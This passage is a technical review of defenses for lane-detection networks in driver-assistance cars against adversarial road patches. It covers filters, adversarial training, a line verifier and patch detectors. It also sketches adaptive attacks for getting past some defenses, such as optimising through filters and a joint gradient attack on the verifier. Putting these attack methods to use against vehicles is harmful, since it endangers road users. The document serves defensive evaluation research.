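For networks that output a path, the usual score is the distance between that path and the one a human drove. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between this distance and closed-loop performance (−0.36, $p = 0.43$). A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which rates a short simulation of the planned path, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight systems. PSLD works on the same principle, and both suggest that even a crude simulation of the car's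 movement is more useful than a precise comparison of lines.

### The minimum test for a lane defense

A defense should at least be tested in closed loop with and without the attack, each time with the defense on and off. The drives with neither attack nor defense show whether the car normally stays in its lane, which three of the four networks in the 2021 comparison often failed to do. The drives with only the attack show whether the attack works.

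The attacker has to know the defense and optimize against the complete system, including the controller and any steering limits. Patches made for other networks are also worth trying, since they can work better than those made for the target.

For each drive, researchers should report the largest deviation in metres and the time the car took to reach the lane line. They should list any stop or handover to the driver separately. The roads should include real bends so that a defense cannot pass by making the car go straight.

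The defense also needs a long test on ordinary roads with shadows, repairs, roadworks and rain, to measure false alarms per hour and any loss of steering quality. LanEvil++ has difficult scenes but too little driving for this test, because its roughly 36,000 test images with illusions amount to half an hour at twenty frames a second.

The number of drives limits what anyone can conclude. If no attack succeeds in 40 independent drives, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, it takes 30 hours without a false alarm to show that false alarms occur less than once every ten hours on average.

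## Filtering the image and training on attacked images

A manufacturer can try to make lane detection more robust without adding a sensor or a map. It can filter each camera image before the lane network receives it, to try to remove the attacker's pattern, or retrain the network on attacked images so that it learns to find the right lane despite the pattern. Filtering is easy to add to an existing network, but it failed against the dirty road patch. Retraining looks more promising, though most of the evidence comes from tasks other than lane detection.

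### Five filters against the dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues tested five filters on openpilot. Other researchers had developed them mainly for networks that classify images, and none requires retraining the lane network.

- JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely than the broad changes in brightness. The tests used six quality settings, from 50 down to 1.
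- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to fewer levels. An ordinary image has 256 levels per colour (8 bits), and the tests went from 128 levels (7 bits) down to 4 (2 bits).
- Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel to drown out the attacker's changes. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation was about 13 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.
- Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, in a square between 5 and 20 pixels wide.
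- An autoencoder is a network that compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. If it has learned only from normal driving images, it should be poor at rebuilding anything that such images do not contain. Sato and colleagues trained four designs on comma's public recordings, leaving out the 80 test scenarios.

At its strongest settings, every filter stopped some attacks but also made the car leave its lane in some drives without an attack. At the settings where normal driving still succeeded in all 80 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 99 to 100% of them. The standard for normal driving was also lenient, because a car that wandered within its lane still passed.

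Two other studies tried the same filters except the autoencoder. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* applied them to three lane detection networks that had mistaken stripes of sunlight for lane lines. Noise and median blur prevented almost none of these errors at any setting. JPEG compression at low quality visibly damaged the image and would probably have harmed normal lane keeping.

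*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tested the filters on a system that uses a camera to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With noise or median blur, the attack still caused a hazard every time, and the filters also caused hazards in normal frames.

### Why filters remove lane lines before dirt

A filter can only help if it can exploit a difference between the attacker's pattern and the lane lines. Median blur exploits width, because it removes stripes that fill less than half of the square around each pixel. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lane line 12 cm wide covers $120/d$ pixels at a distance of $d$ metres. A 5-pixel square therefore removes the line beyond 48 m, a 10-pixel square beyond 24 m and a 20-pixel square beyond 12 m. A smear of dirt 30 cm wide survives each filter up to two and a half times that distance.

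Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels, which can erase markings that contrast only slightly with the road. If the asphalt has a brightness of 90, the dirt 120 and the lane line 200, rounding to 16 levels gives 85, 119 and 204, so the dirt is still there. With four levels (0, 85, 170 and 255), asphalt and dirt both become 85 and the dirt disappears, but so does a worn lane line with a brightness of 125.

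An attacker who knows about the four levels could print greys of 120 and 130 instead. The filter would round these to 85 and 170, turning a barely visible difference into a strong one. The camera's automatic exposure would make this easier, because Sato and colleagues noticed that it kept the images similar under most of their lighting conditions.

The autoencoder should remove whatever is unusual for a road. But real roads have dirt, stains and repairs, so recordings of ordinary driving include them. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild these marks may also rebuild the attacker's dirt.

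Sato and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because they were designed to disrupt digital changes too faint for people to see. This is probably right, but filters are not reliable against faint changes either. The patches in the cruise control study were invisible to the human eye, and adding noise still did not stop them.

A coordinated pattern can survive random noise that is stronger at each pixel. If a network adds up $n$ pixels, each with a plus or minus sign, an attacker who knows the signs can change every pixel by 4 levels in the harmful direction and shift the total by $4n$. Random noise with a standard deviation of 13 levels mostly cancels out and shifts the total by about $13\sqrt{n}$. For a region of 100 by 100 pixels, the attack shifts the total by 40,000 and the noise by about 1,300. Real networks are more complicated, but they also combine many pixels, so the same thing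 can happen in them.

Sato and colleagues apparently did not optimize their patches against the filters, so an adaptive attacker should do at least as well as they did. Such an attacker would add the filter $T$ to the simulation and minimize $\mathcal{L}(T(x(P)))$ instead of $\mathcal{L}(x(P))$, where $x(P)$ is the image with patch $P$ in it. Rounding and medians give poor gradients, but the attacker can compute them as if the filter left the image unchanged. If the filter adds noise, the attacker can average over many random draws of the noise.

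### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training takes the attack into account while the network is learning. For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, an image $x$ and the correct answer $y$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the network's error $L$, with no pixel changing by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case error. Because the weights change during training, the training program computes a new attack for each batch of images.

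The usual inner loop is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with a small or zero change and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big)$$

a few times. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error, then cuts off anything beyond the limit. The program then updates the weights once, using the attacked image, and moves on to the next batch.

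For a patch on the road, the attacker's choice is the patch $P$ itself, which has to work in every frame as the car approaches. Let $x_t(P)$ be frame $t$ with the patch drawn in the correct perspective, $\rho_\theta(d;\,x_t(P))$ the path that results from the network's output at distance $d$, and $\rho_t^*(d)$ the correct path. One possible objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_t\sum_d \big(\rho_\theta(d;\,x_t(P)) - \rho_t^*(d)\big)^2\Big].$$

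The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the patches that the attacker could plausibly lay. To match the dirty road patch, it would allow only greys darker than the lane line, with the real lines reprinted on top. The inner loop adds up the gradients from all the frames, adjusts the patch and brings it back into $\mathcal{P}$.

With ten inner steps and a clip of 20 frames, each update in this method takes 220 passes through the network, compared with 20 in normal training. The method also still leaves out the steering. To include it, the training program would have to redraw the later frames after each step, as Sato and colleagues did when they computed their patch. Minimizing PSLD, the simulated deviation that Sato and Chen designed for use during training, might take less computation.

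### The attack used in training decides what the network learns

A network trained against faint changes to every pixel learns to give less weight to faint detail, which may do little against a clearly visible pattern. One trained against a single small, strong patch may learn to ignore such patches but remain vulnerable to anything larger.

Object detection provides the best evidence of this. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find people wearing clothing that hides them from the network. Some of these attacks use a small printed patch, while others cover the whole garment with a pattern.

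Training on small patches alone gave poor protection against the patterned clothing. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch size, robustness against various attacks fell sharply. They suspect that a large patch obscures so much of the object that the network has too little left to learn from.

Their solution makes two kinds of change to each training image. The program places a patch at random on each object, divides it into a grid and keeps the half of the squares where changes affect the error most. It then adds faint noise, at most 4 levels out of 255, to the whole image. It updates both the attack and the weights in a single pass through the network, so training takes about as long as normal training.

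A detector trained in this way had an average precision (a score that combines missed and false detections, with 100% being perfect) of 60.2% against one type of patterned clothing and 56.4% against another. The first score was 29.7 points higher than that of the best earlier defense. Li and colleagues tested against attackers who knew the defense, so this is good evidence that adversarial training can work against a visible pattern in the real world. But the clothing has to hide a person from the detector, whereas a road patch has to make a detected lane line bend slightly, and a network that resists one attack may not resist the other.

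Li and colleagues vary the position of the patch because a network could otherwise use the patch to work out where the object is. Varying the position matters even more for roads, because a road patch would normally lie in the middle of the lane. If every patch in the training images lay there, the network could learn that the middle of the patch is the middle of the lane. It would then do very well in tests with centred patches, but an attacker could steer the car by laying a plain grey sheet half a metre to one side.

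Robustness to one type of attack also failed to carry over to another in *Off the Rails*. One of its four planning networks had an image encoder trained on altered images to make it more robust. This network held up best against a printed-style patch on one recorded drive, where its performance fell by 10.2%, though the attack still counted as successful. Attacks that changed the image digitally still severely degraded its performance.

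For lanes, the training attacks would have to include at least long dirty patches and false white lines. A dirty patch bends the lines that the network detects, while a false white line adds a new one. A network trained to resist dirty patches might therefore still detect a false white line as a lane marking.

### Robust segmentation networks under stronger attacks

Many lane networks are segmentation networks, so results for other segmentation networks are relevant. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) re-tested 22 networks trained to be robust. Earlier papers had reported that such networks resisted attacks and were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images. Halmosi and colleagues found this suspicious because making an image classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy.

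They attacked every image in ten ways, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and counted the most damaging result. The table gives their results for one network design on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Mean IoU measures overlap as the area the network labelled correctly divided by the combined area of its label and the true one, averaged over classes such as road and pedestrian.

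| Training | Pixel accuracy, clean | Pixel accuracy, attacked | Mean IoU, clean | Mean IoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, half of the images attacked | 92.5% | 0.0% | 61.9% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half of the images attacked | 91.8% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| PGD, all images attacked | 83.8% | 51.5% | 32.7% | 16.4% |
| SegPGD, all images attacked | 83.3% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 20.3% |

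SegPGD is a version of PGD adapted to segmentation. With either PGD or SegPGD, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images kept the networks accurate but gave them no robustness. Training only on attacked images gave some robustness but roughly halved the mean IoU on clean images.

The gap between pixel accuracy and IoU is a problem for lane detection because lane lines cover very few pixels. If they fill 3% of an image, a network that labels every pixel "not line" has a pixel accuracy of 97%. IoU is much stricter with thin shapes. When a line 6 pixels wide shifts sideways by 3 pixels, its IoU falls to one third. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are often easier to attack than large ones, and that some networks seem to protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

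The attacks on these networks made faint changes across the whole image, which a road marking cannot do, so the figures do not apply to patches. But no single attack was the strongest against every network, and a defense against patches that seems to work against one or two attacks may likewise fail against a third.

### Noise and adversarial training in the Graz study

*Securing the Lane* (2025), from Graz University of Technology, is the most direct test of these methods on lane networks. It compares Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and adversarial training as defenses against patches in the driving simulator MetaDrive, using the same four networks that Blazevic and colleagues, also at Graz, had attacked a year earlier. Noise and adversarial training significantly reduced the attack's success rate without lowering accuracy, but blur was disappointing.

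The result for blur agrees with the earlier tests, but the result for noise seems to contradict them. There are several possible explanations.

The noise may have served a different purpose. Sato and colleagues added it to the camera images of a finished network that had never learned to cope with it. Blazevic and colleagues had called the benefit of adversarial training questionable, and suggested adding Gaussian noise to the training images as an alternative. In that case the objective is

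$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

which is the same as for adversarial training except that it takes the average over random changes instead of the worst case. The network gets used to noise, so it should lose less accuracy. If the later study followed this suggestion, the two results do not conflict, because they concern different defenses.

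The patches in the 2025 study may also have been easier to disrupt. If each was optimized for a single frame, as in the 2024 study, noise could disrupt the patch more easily than it could a dirty road patch, which has to tolerate changes in position and viewing angle.

If the 2025 study again counted lost lane lines as a successful attack, a defense could lower the success rate by helping the network recover some lines, which would be useful but is different from preventing a false bend.

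The results of Halmosi and colleagues also call for some caution about the finding that adversarial training did not reduce accuracy. The network could have become robust without losing accuracy, because a patch affects only part of the image and resisting it may require a smaller sacrifice. But networks that had gained no robustness also kept their accuracy. To tell whether a retrained network is robust, researchers have to compute new patches against it, with several different attacks.

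### Which network to harden

Some systems use one network to mark the lane and a second to calculate the steering. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examines such a system in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The system's second network uses both the marked lane and the original camera image to choose a steering angle.

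Small changes aimed at the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane network needed much larger changes to do similar damage. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, as the signed-pixel calculation would suggest. Adversarially training only the steering network made it much less sensitive and improved safety in the closed-loop drives.

The improvement is encouraging because it appeared in the driving as well as in the network's output. However, the attacks were faint digital changes to the images inside the system, which someone who can only mark the road cannot make. The thesis does not test patches.

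Hardening the lane network would not have protected this car, because the camera image also reached the steering network directly. In openpilot 0.11, the lane lines are only for display, so the result suggests that a manufacturer with a similar design would have to use attacked images to train the part that produces the driving actions.

### Changing the network from frame to frame

A car could keep changing its network so that an attacker never knows which one to target, rather than rely on one network prepared for every attack. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *AdROD* for detectors of objects such as stop signs. They argue that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attacks it includes, and that nobody can anticipate every attack.

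AdROD starts with an ordinary detector. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns random numbers into small adjustments to the detector's weights, which produces a slightly different detector each time. Each detector also transforms the image in its own way before processing it. In the basic set-up, ten detectors process each frame, and the system keeps every object that any of them finds. Training uses only normal images.

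Wu and colleagues considered attackers who know everything about the system except its random numbers. AdROD outperformed five other defenses and handled unfamiliar attacks better than adversarial training did. In a simulator that included vehicle control, the car stopped safely at a stop sign with an adversarial patch.

Running ten detectors instead of one cut the speed on a small computer for vehicles from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses a single detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears, and only then switches on the rest.

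Neither version would transfer to lanes without changes. Keeping every detection makes sense for stop signs, because missing one is worse than seeing one too many, but a car needs a single lane to follow. It could take the median of the ten detected lanes, which would protect it as long as the patch misled fewer than half of the networks in the same direction. The trigger is a bigger problem, because an attack may bend the detected lane without making it disappear. If the car had to run all ten networks continuously at 5.4 frames a second, a full-strength attack could push it onto a highway lane line within about four to six frames.

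An attacker can also optimize a patch for the average over many random networks,

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(f_z(x(P)))\big],$$

where $z$ stands for the random numbers. The attacker then does not need to know which networks the car is using. Whether this works depends on how much the networks really differ. Wu and colleagues had to limit how far the adjustments could go, since some settings made the detector less accurate and others made it less robust.

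### The missing test for lanes

No published study appears to have shown that a retrained lane network keeps a car in its lane when the attacker computes a new road patch against that network. *Securing the Lane* tested lane networks against patches in a driving simulator, but its result applies to such an attacker only if new patches were computed for each defended network. The Waterloo thesis measured how the car drove but used no patches. PBCAT and AdROD were tested against attackers who knew the defense, but for object detection.

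The attacker in such a test should start from several patterns in case the first search gets stuck, and should be free to use attacks that the network wasn't trained on. If the network trained on patches 12 m long, the test should include 36 m patches, off-centre patches and white lines. If patches made for the undefended network work better against the retrained network than patches made for it directly, the retraining has probably spoiled the gradients that the attack relies on without making the network much more robust.

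Retraining could also make the network less likely to follow unusual lanes that are real. At roadworks, a network trained to give less weight to dirty asphalt and extra lines might steer straight ahead where the real lane shifts.

Some of this testing could start on a small scale. TU Graz's *Robust Perception at the Edge* proposes a master's project to compare lightweight defenses against printed patches, using a model car with a Raspberry Pi computer. Planned measurements include the car's sideways error, the number of handovers per kilometre and each defense's running time.

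## A second network that checks each detected line

A manufacturer can also leave the lane network unchanged and use a second, much smaller network to check each line it detects. Finding lines is hard because there may be any number of them, anywhere in the image. Checking a line is easier because its location is already given, and the network only has to classify whether a line is really there. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, built such a verifier. It needs only the camera image and the coordinates of the detected line, so it should work with any network that outputs lines, though they tested it only with LaneNet.

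### How the verifier straightens a line

Lane lines cross the image at many angles and bend either way. To make them comparable, the verifier turns each one into a straightened image:

1. It fits a cubic polynomial to the detected points by least squares.
2. At each pixel along this curve, it cuts out a thin strip of the camera image that crosses the curve, at an angle set by the curve's slope.
3. It rotates the strips until they are horizontal, stacks them and resizes the result to 128 by 40 pixels.

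A real line becomes a vertical stripe down the middle, solid or dashed. If the detected line leaves the paint, the stripe runs off to one side, and the middle shows only asphalt.

A network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer then classifies the straightened image as real or false. The convolutional filters are 3 pixels wide and move 3 pixels at a time. In effect, the network examines a grid of 14 by 4 squares, each 9 pixels wide, and adds up the evidence from all of them. The convolutional layers are essential, because a purely linear model missed 88 to 97% of false lines.

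Straightening removes the curve's shape, so the verifier checks only for paint along the curve, not whether the lane bends too sharply. This makes it a useful addition to a tracking filter, which soon accepts a false bend if the car follows it. The dirty road patch leaves the real lines visible, so a detected line that bends away from them should fail the check in a single frame.

The check adds about 3 milliseconds per frame. On the test computer, this slowed lane detection by roughly 10%, from 29.8 to 27 frames a second. A faster lane network would slow by a larger percentage. By the same estimate, one that ran at 52.6 frames a second would drop to 45.5.

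### False lines for training

No collection of false lane lines existed, so Xu and colleagues made their own from TuSimple's highway images. They used the labelled lines as real examples. For the false ones, they drew curves that start on a real line near the car and move away from it farther ahead, then straightened the image along those curves.

One real line can produce any number of false ones, so false examples outnumbered real ones. To compensate, Xu and colleagues used focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly. They also used adversarial training, with a higher penalty for missing a false line than for flagging a real one.

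The verifier's accuracy probably depends heavily on how far the false lines in its training data stray from the paint. A false bend with a 1.6 km radius is sharp enough to pull a car out of its lane, yet the detected line is only 12.5 cm off the paint at 20 m, about the width of the line itself, and 50 cm off at 40 m. Because of perspective, the stretch from 6 to 20 m fills over three quarters of a straightened image that reaches to 60 m. Most of the image would therefore look almost like a real line, and a verifier trained mainly on sharper deviations might accept it.

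### Results by type of attack

Xu and colleagues tested three attacks on TuSimple images. The bounded attack changes every pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which a road marking cannot do. The fixed patch is a square of 100 by 100 pixels, like a sticker on the lens, whose pixels the attacker can change without limit. The variable patch shrinks with distance, like an object on the road, and corresponds to a real patch about 3 feet (0.9 m) square. They set the verifier's threshold so that it flagged 5% of real lines in a separate set of images.

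| Attack | False lines missed, attacker ignores the verifier | False lines missed, adaptive attacker | Real lines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 3.9% | 9.8% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Fixed patch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9–4.2% |
| Variable patch | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.5–5.3% |

The verifier therefore detected 96% of the non-adaptive bounded attacks, 90% of the adaptive ones and about 98% or more of the patch attacks.

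The patch results look best but are the weakest evidence for the verifier. The bounded attack gave the attacker almost complete control, and its false lines overlapped the attacker's target with an IoU of 0.72. Fixed patches reached only 0.205 and variable patches 0.082, because they changed the detected lines only nearby. Xu and colleagues therefore straightened the image along the line the attacker wanted instead of the one LaneNet detected, so the verifier was often rejecting lines that the patches had failed to create.

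The dirty road patch also covers at least 150 times the area of a 3-foot patch. A larger patch gives the attacker more room both to bend the detected line and to hide the change from the verifier.

### How the results depend on the threshold

The manufacturer can set the verifier to flag fewer real lines, but it then misses more false ones:

| Real lines flagged | Bounded, non-adaptive: missed | Bounded, adaptive: missed | Fixed patch, adaptive: missed | Variable patch, adaptive: missed |
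|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier misses almost half of the adaptive bounded attacks, six times as many as at 5%.

### False flags per second

Suppose the verifier flags 4% of real lines and checks two lines in each of 20 frames a second. It then raises

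$$0.04 \times 2 \times 20 = 1.6$$

false flags a second, or 5,760 an hour. At the 1% setting there would still be 1,440 an hour.

The obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flags in a row on the same line. Let $N = 144{,}000$ be the number of checks an hour, $p$ the share of real lines flagged, and $\rho$ the chance that a falsely flagged line is flagged again in the next frame. The number of false alarms an hour, if the car needs $k$ flags in a row, is about

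$$N\,p\,(1-\rho)\,\rho^{\,k-1}.$$

If errors are independent from frame to frame, $\rho$ equals $p$, and false alarms quickly become rare. If each false flag has a 90% chance of repeating, waiting helps very little:

| Flags in a row needed | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, 90% chance of repeating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,530 | 576 |
| 2 | 221 | 518 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 467 |
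| 4 | 0.35 | 420 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 378 |
| 20 | practically none | 78 |

With these correlated errors, reducing false alarms to one an hour would require about 61 flags in a row, or three seconds. A full-strength attack needs only about one second.

Real errors are probably much closer to the correlated case. At 29 m/s the car moves 1.45 m between frames, so successive straightened images show mostly the same stretch of road. Zhang and colleagues point out that US and British crash databases list shadows and reflections as contributing factors, so some false alarms would also come when driving is already difficult. Xu and colleagues tested single images instead of continuous drives, so their figures do not measure how errors cluster.

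If errors were independent, requiring more consecutive flags at a loose threshold would work better than requiring fewer at a strict one. At the 4% setting, requiring five flags in a row would cause one false alarm in about 70 hours and still catch 89% of adaptive bounded attacks within half a second. At the 1% setting, requiring three in a row would cause one false alarm in about 7 hours and catch only 52%.

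If the alarm needs five flags in a row, an attacker who knows this can evade it with a patch that fools the verifier only in every fifth frame. Counting flags over a longer period, such as requiring eight in the last ten frames, would make this harder.

### An attack in two stages

The adaptive attacker in these tests knew the verifier but attacked the two networks one after the other. The attack first changed the camera image until LaneNet detected the desired false line. It then straightened the image along that line, changed the straightened image until the verifier accepted it, and copied those changes back into the camera image.

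Xu and colleagues split their attack into two stages because their straightening step blocked the gradients that show how each camera pixel affects the verifier's score. But the second stage does not account for whether its changes spoil the first stage's result. When they repeated the two stages up to four times, the share of false lines that the verifier missed fell from 9.8% to 4.4%. An attack that gets weaker when its stages are repeated is probably not close to the best possible attack, so the 90% detection rate probably overstates the verifier's robustness.

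David Wagner, one of the verifier's creators, had helped show that blocked gradients can be misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers and found that seven relied on blocked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Their main technique runs the blocking step as the defense does, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends building a differentiable version of the step where possible.

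### A joint attack was feasible

For the straightening step, such a version is fairly simple. The attacker chooses the false line, so the program can hold its curve $c$ fixed. Each pixel of the straightened image is then a weighted average of a few camera pixels, which makes the whole step a multiplication by a fixed matrix $A_c$. With $x$ as the attacked image, $\mathcal{L}$ as the loss for the lane network and $g$ as the verifier's score for a false line, the attacker can minimize

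$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \mu\, g(A_c x)$$

directly, because the gradient of the second term is just $\mu A_c^T \nabla g$. The program can update the curve now and then to match what the lane network really detects.

The attacker could even compute gradients through the curve fitting. In *End-to-end Lane Detection through Differentiable Least-Squares Fitting*, Van Gansbeke, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019) had already done this for a least-squares lane fit, which uses only matrix operations. They wanted to train a better lane network, also on TuSimple images, but an attacker can use the same calculation. Xu and colleagues list a differentiable adaptive attack as future work.

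Minimizing a weighted sum can still fail, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain. The program may waste its changes on making an image look ever more harmless to the detector while the main network still gives the right answer. Their attack works on only one network at a time, whichever still needs to be fooled. It also removes from each step the part that would affect the other network:

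$$\nabla\mathcal{L} - \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

This attack broke four published detectors, all of which did worse than random guessing. Against one, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 100%, with the detector's false alarm rate at 5%.

Those detectors protected image classifiers. A joint attack on lane perception could be harder because one printed pattern would have to keep fooling both networks as the car approaches. No published study appears to have tried such an attack on the lane verifier or tested the verifier in closed loop, so it is unknown whether the verifier would flag a false line early enough to keep a car in its lane.

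### False lines that look like paint

The verifier would probably accept a false line made with white tape, so an attacker may not need to do anything more to get past it. The false lines in the verifier's training data lead away from the paint, mostly onto bare asphalt, so it learns to recognize markings but doesn't learn which ones belong on the road.

The stripes of sunlight in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* pose the same problem. The stripes that worked most reliably were 6 to 36 cm wide, about the width of real lines. Two parallel stripes made the simulated car leave its lane, but a single stripe did not. Nobody appears to have tested the verifier on such stripes. Training it to treat them as false lines might help, but could also make it flag more real lines as false in patchy shade.

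### A checker without a neural network

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks lane lines with conventional image processing, which is easier to analyse than a neural network. The monitor first tests whether the two proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart. It then picks out edges and bright areas in the image and searches for the place that best matches the shape of each proposed line. It accepts a line only if the match is strong enough and lies where the lane network put the line.

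On recorded openpilot drives, the monitor caught several real detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. In tests with a model car, it also rejected every false line that the researchers made with extra tape on the floor. However, it wrongly rejected lines that were badly faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow to run on every frame.

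Jackson and colleagues also worried about bands of sunlight on a concrete barrier that look like lane lines, so they added a version that uses lidar to check that the detected line lies on the ground. This catches a line on a barrier but not a false marking on the road, which is as flat as real paint. They did not test optimized road patches.

### Later detectors

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a later paper on detecting adversarial images in general, trains the detector on images optimized to fool both it and the network it protects. Training a lane verifier this way would mean computing these joint attacks through the straightening step. Xu and colleagues also used adversarial training, but their own adaptive attack did not optimize against both networks at once.

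Some newer detectors have not been tested against attackers who know about them. *AD$^2$* assumes that attackers are unaware of its detector, and argues that adaptive attacks would be difficult because they require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument does not apply to road markings, which an attacker can optimize on a computer and then print.

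## Finding or masking patches, with and without guarantees

A lane verifier checks the lines a network has output. Other defenses look for the patch itself, so the car can raise an alarm or mask the patch from the network. Researchers developed most of these defenses for segmentation networks, which some lane detectors use. Some rely on signs that known patches leave behind, while certified defenses come with a proof that no patch up to a given size can succeed undetected, whatever is printed on it.

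### Looking for unusually strong activations

The layers of a network turn an image into stacks of coarser images, called channels, whose values are called activations. Adversarial patches tend to produce much larger activations than ordinary scenery. *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) presents Z-Mask, which uses these large activations to find the patch and black it out.

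Z-Mask needs the normal mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, measured on 500 clean images. In a new image, it converts every activation $h$ to

$$z = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A single large value of $z$ may occur by chance, so Z-Mask averages $z$ over large windows and then over smaller ones, which leaves only connected areas. It does this for both early and deep layers. Early layers locate a patch precisely but also respond to harmless objects, while deep layers distinguish patches from harmless objects better but locate the patch only roughly. The mask covers areas that stand out in both. If the overall score exceeds a threshold, the network runs again on the masked image.

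Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask on Cityscapes. Their largest patch measured 600 by 300 pixels, or 8.6% of the 2,048 by 1,024 image. The table gives the mean IoU.

| Network | No patch | Large patch, no defense | Large patch, Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 77.8% | 53.2% | 69.1% |
| BiSeNet | 68.7% | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| ICNet | 78.5% | 43.0% | 74.7% |

Z-Mask detected every patch in this test. It also worked on photographs of printed patches made to fool object detectors. A photo with a patch scored higher than a clean photo in almost 99% of pairs.

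Two adaptive attacks did no better than ordinary patches. One tried to spoil the mask and the other to keep the score below the threshold, and both balanced this aim against fooling DDRNet. The patches that escaped detection barely changed DDRNet's labels. Rossolini and colleagues argue that an attacker has to weaken the activations to escape detection, and that this also weakens the attack.

That argument is plausible for attacks that have to change large parts of the image, but a road patch only has to bend a thin line slightly. Mean IoU on Cityscapes cannot measure such an error because the dataset's standard labels count lane markings as road. The tests also left out the pixels inside the patch, which is where the lane lines are when the patch lies on the road. A patch with activations weak enough to escape Z-Mask might still steer a car out of its lane, but no study cited here has measured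 this.

Blacking out a road patch also removes the real lane lines, up to 36 m of them with the longest patch that Sato and colleagues tested. For lane centering, raising an alarm when a patch is detected is probably more useful than masking it.

### Following a patch from frame to frame

When Z-Mask detects a patch, the second run roughly doubles the processing time. *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2023) presents ACAT, a method that avoids most of these second runs. Once Z-Mask has found a patch, ACAT identifies the channels that are more active inside the patch than outside and gives them more weight in the next frame. It can then find the patch in an early layer and mask it there, before it affects the deeper layers.

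On Cityscapes videos with a patch pasted in, Z-Mask's masks overlapped the patch with an IoU of 0.66 to 0.75. ACAT reached 0.86 to 0.92 when it started from a perfect mask.

Both methods did less well on adversarial billboards placed in nine scenes in the CARLA simulator. The billboards lowered BiSeNet's mean IoU by an average of 6.1 points without a defense, 3.9 with Z-Mask, and 3.6 with ACAT starting from Z-Mask's mask. In one scene, ACAT increased the loss from 2.9 points to 5.9 because Z-Mask gave it a poor starting mask. A wrong mask can do more harm than the attack, and on a road it could hide the only visible lane line.

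*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* calculates which pixels contribute most to a sudden change in the network's output between frames. It divides the image into 20-by-20-pixel squares and paints over the most suspicious ones in a neutral colour. Because the squares are small, they can follow the outline of an irregular patch, and a false detection hides little of the scene.

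### Comparing edges in the image, the depth map and the labels

The outline of a parked car normally appears in the camera image, the estimated depth and the pixel labels. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this agreement to detect attacks on a network that estimates both depth and labels from a single image.

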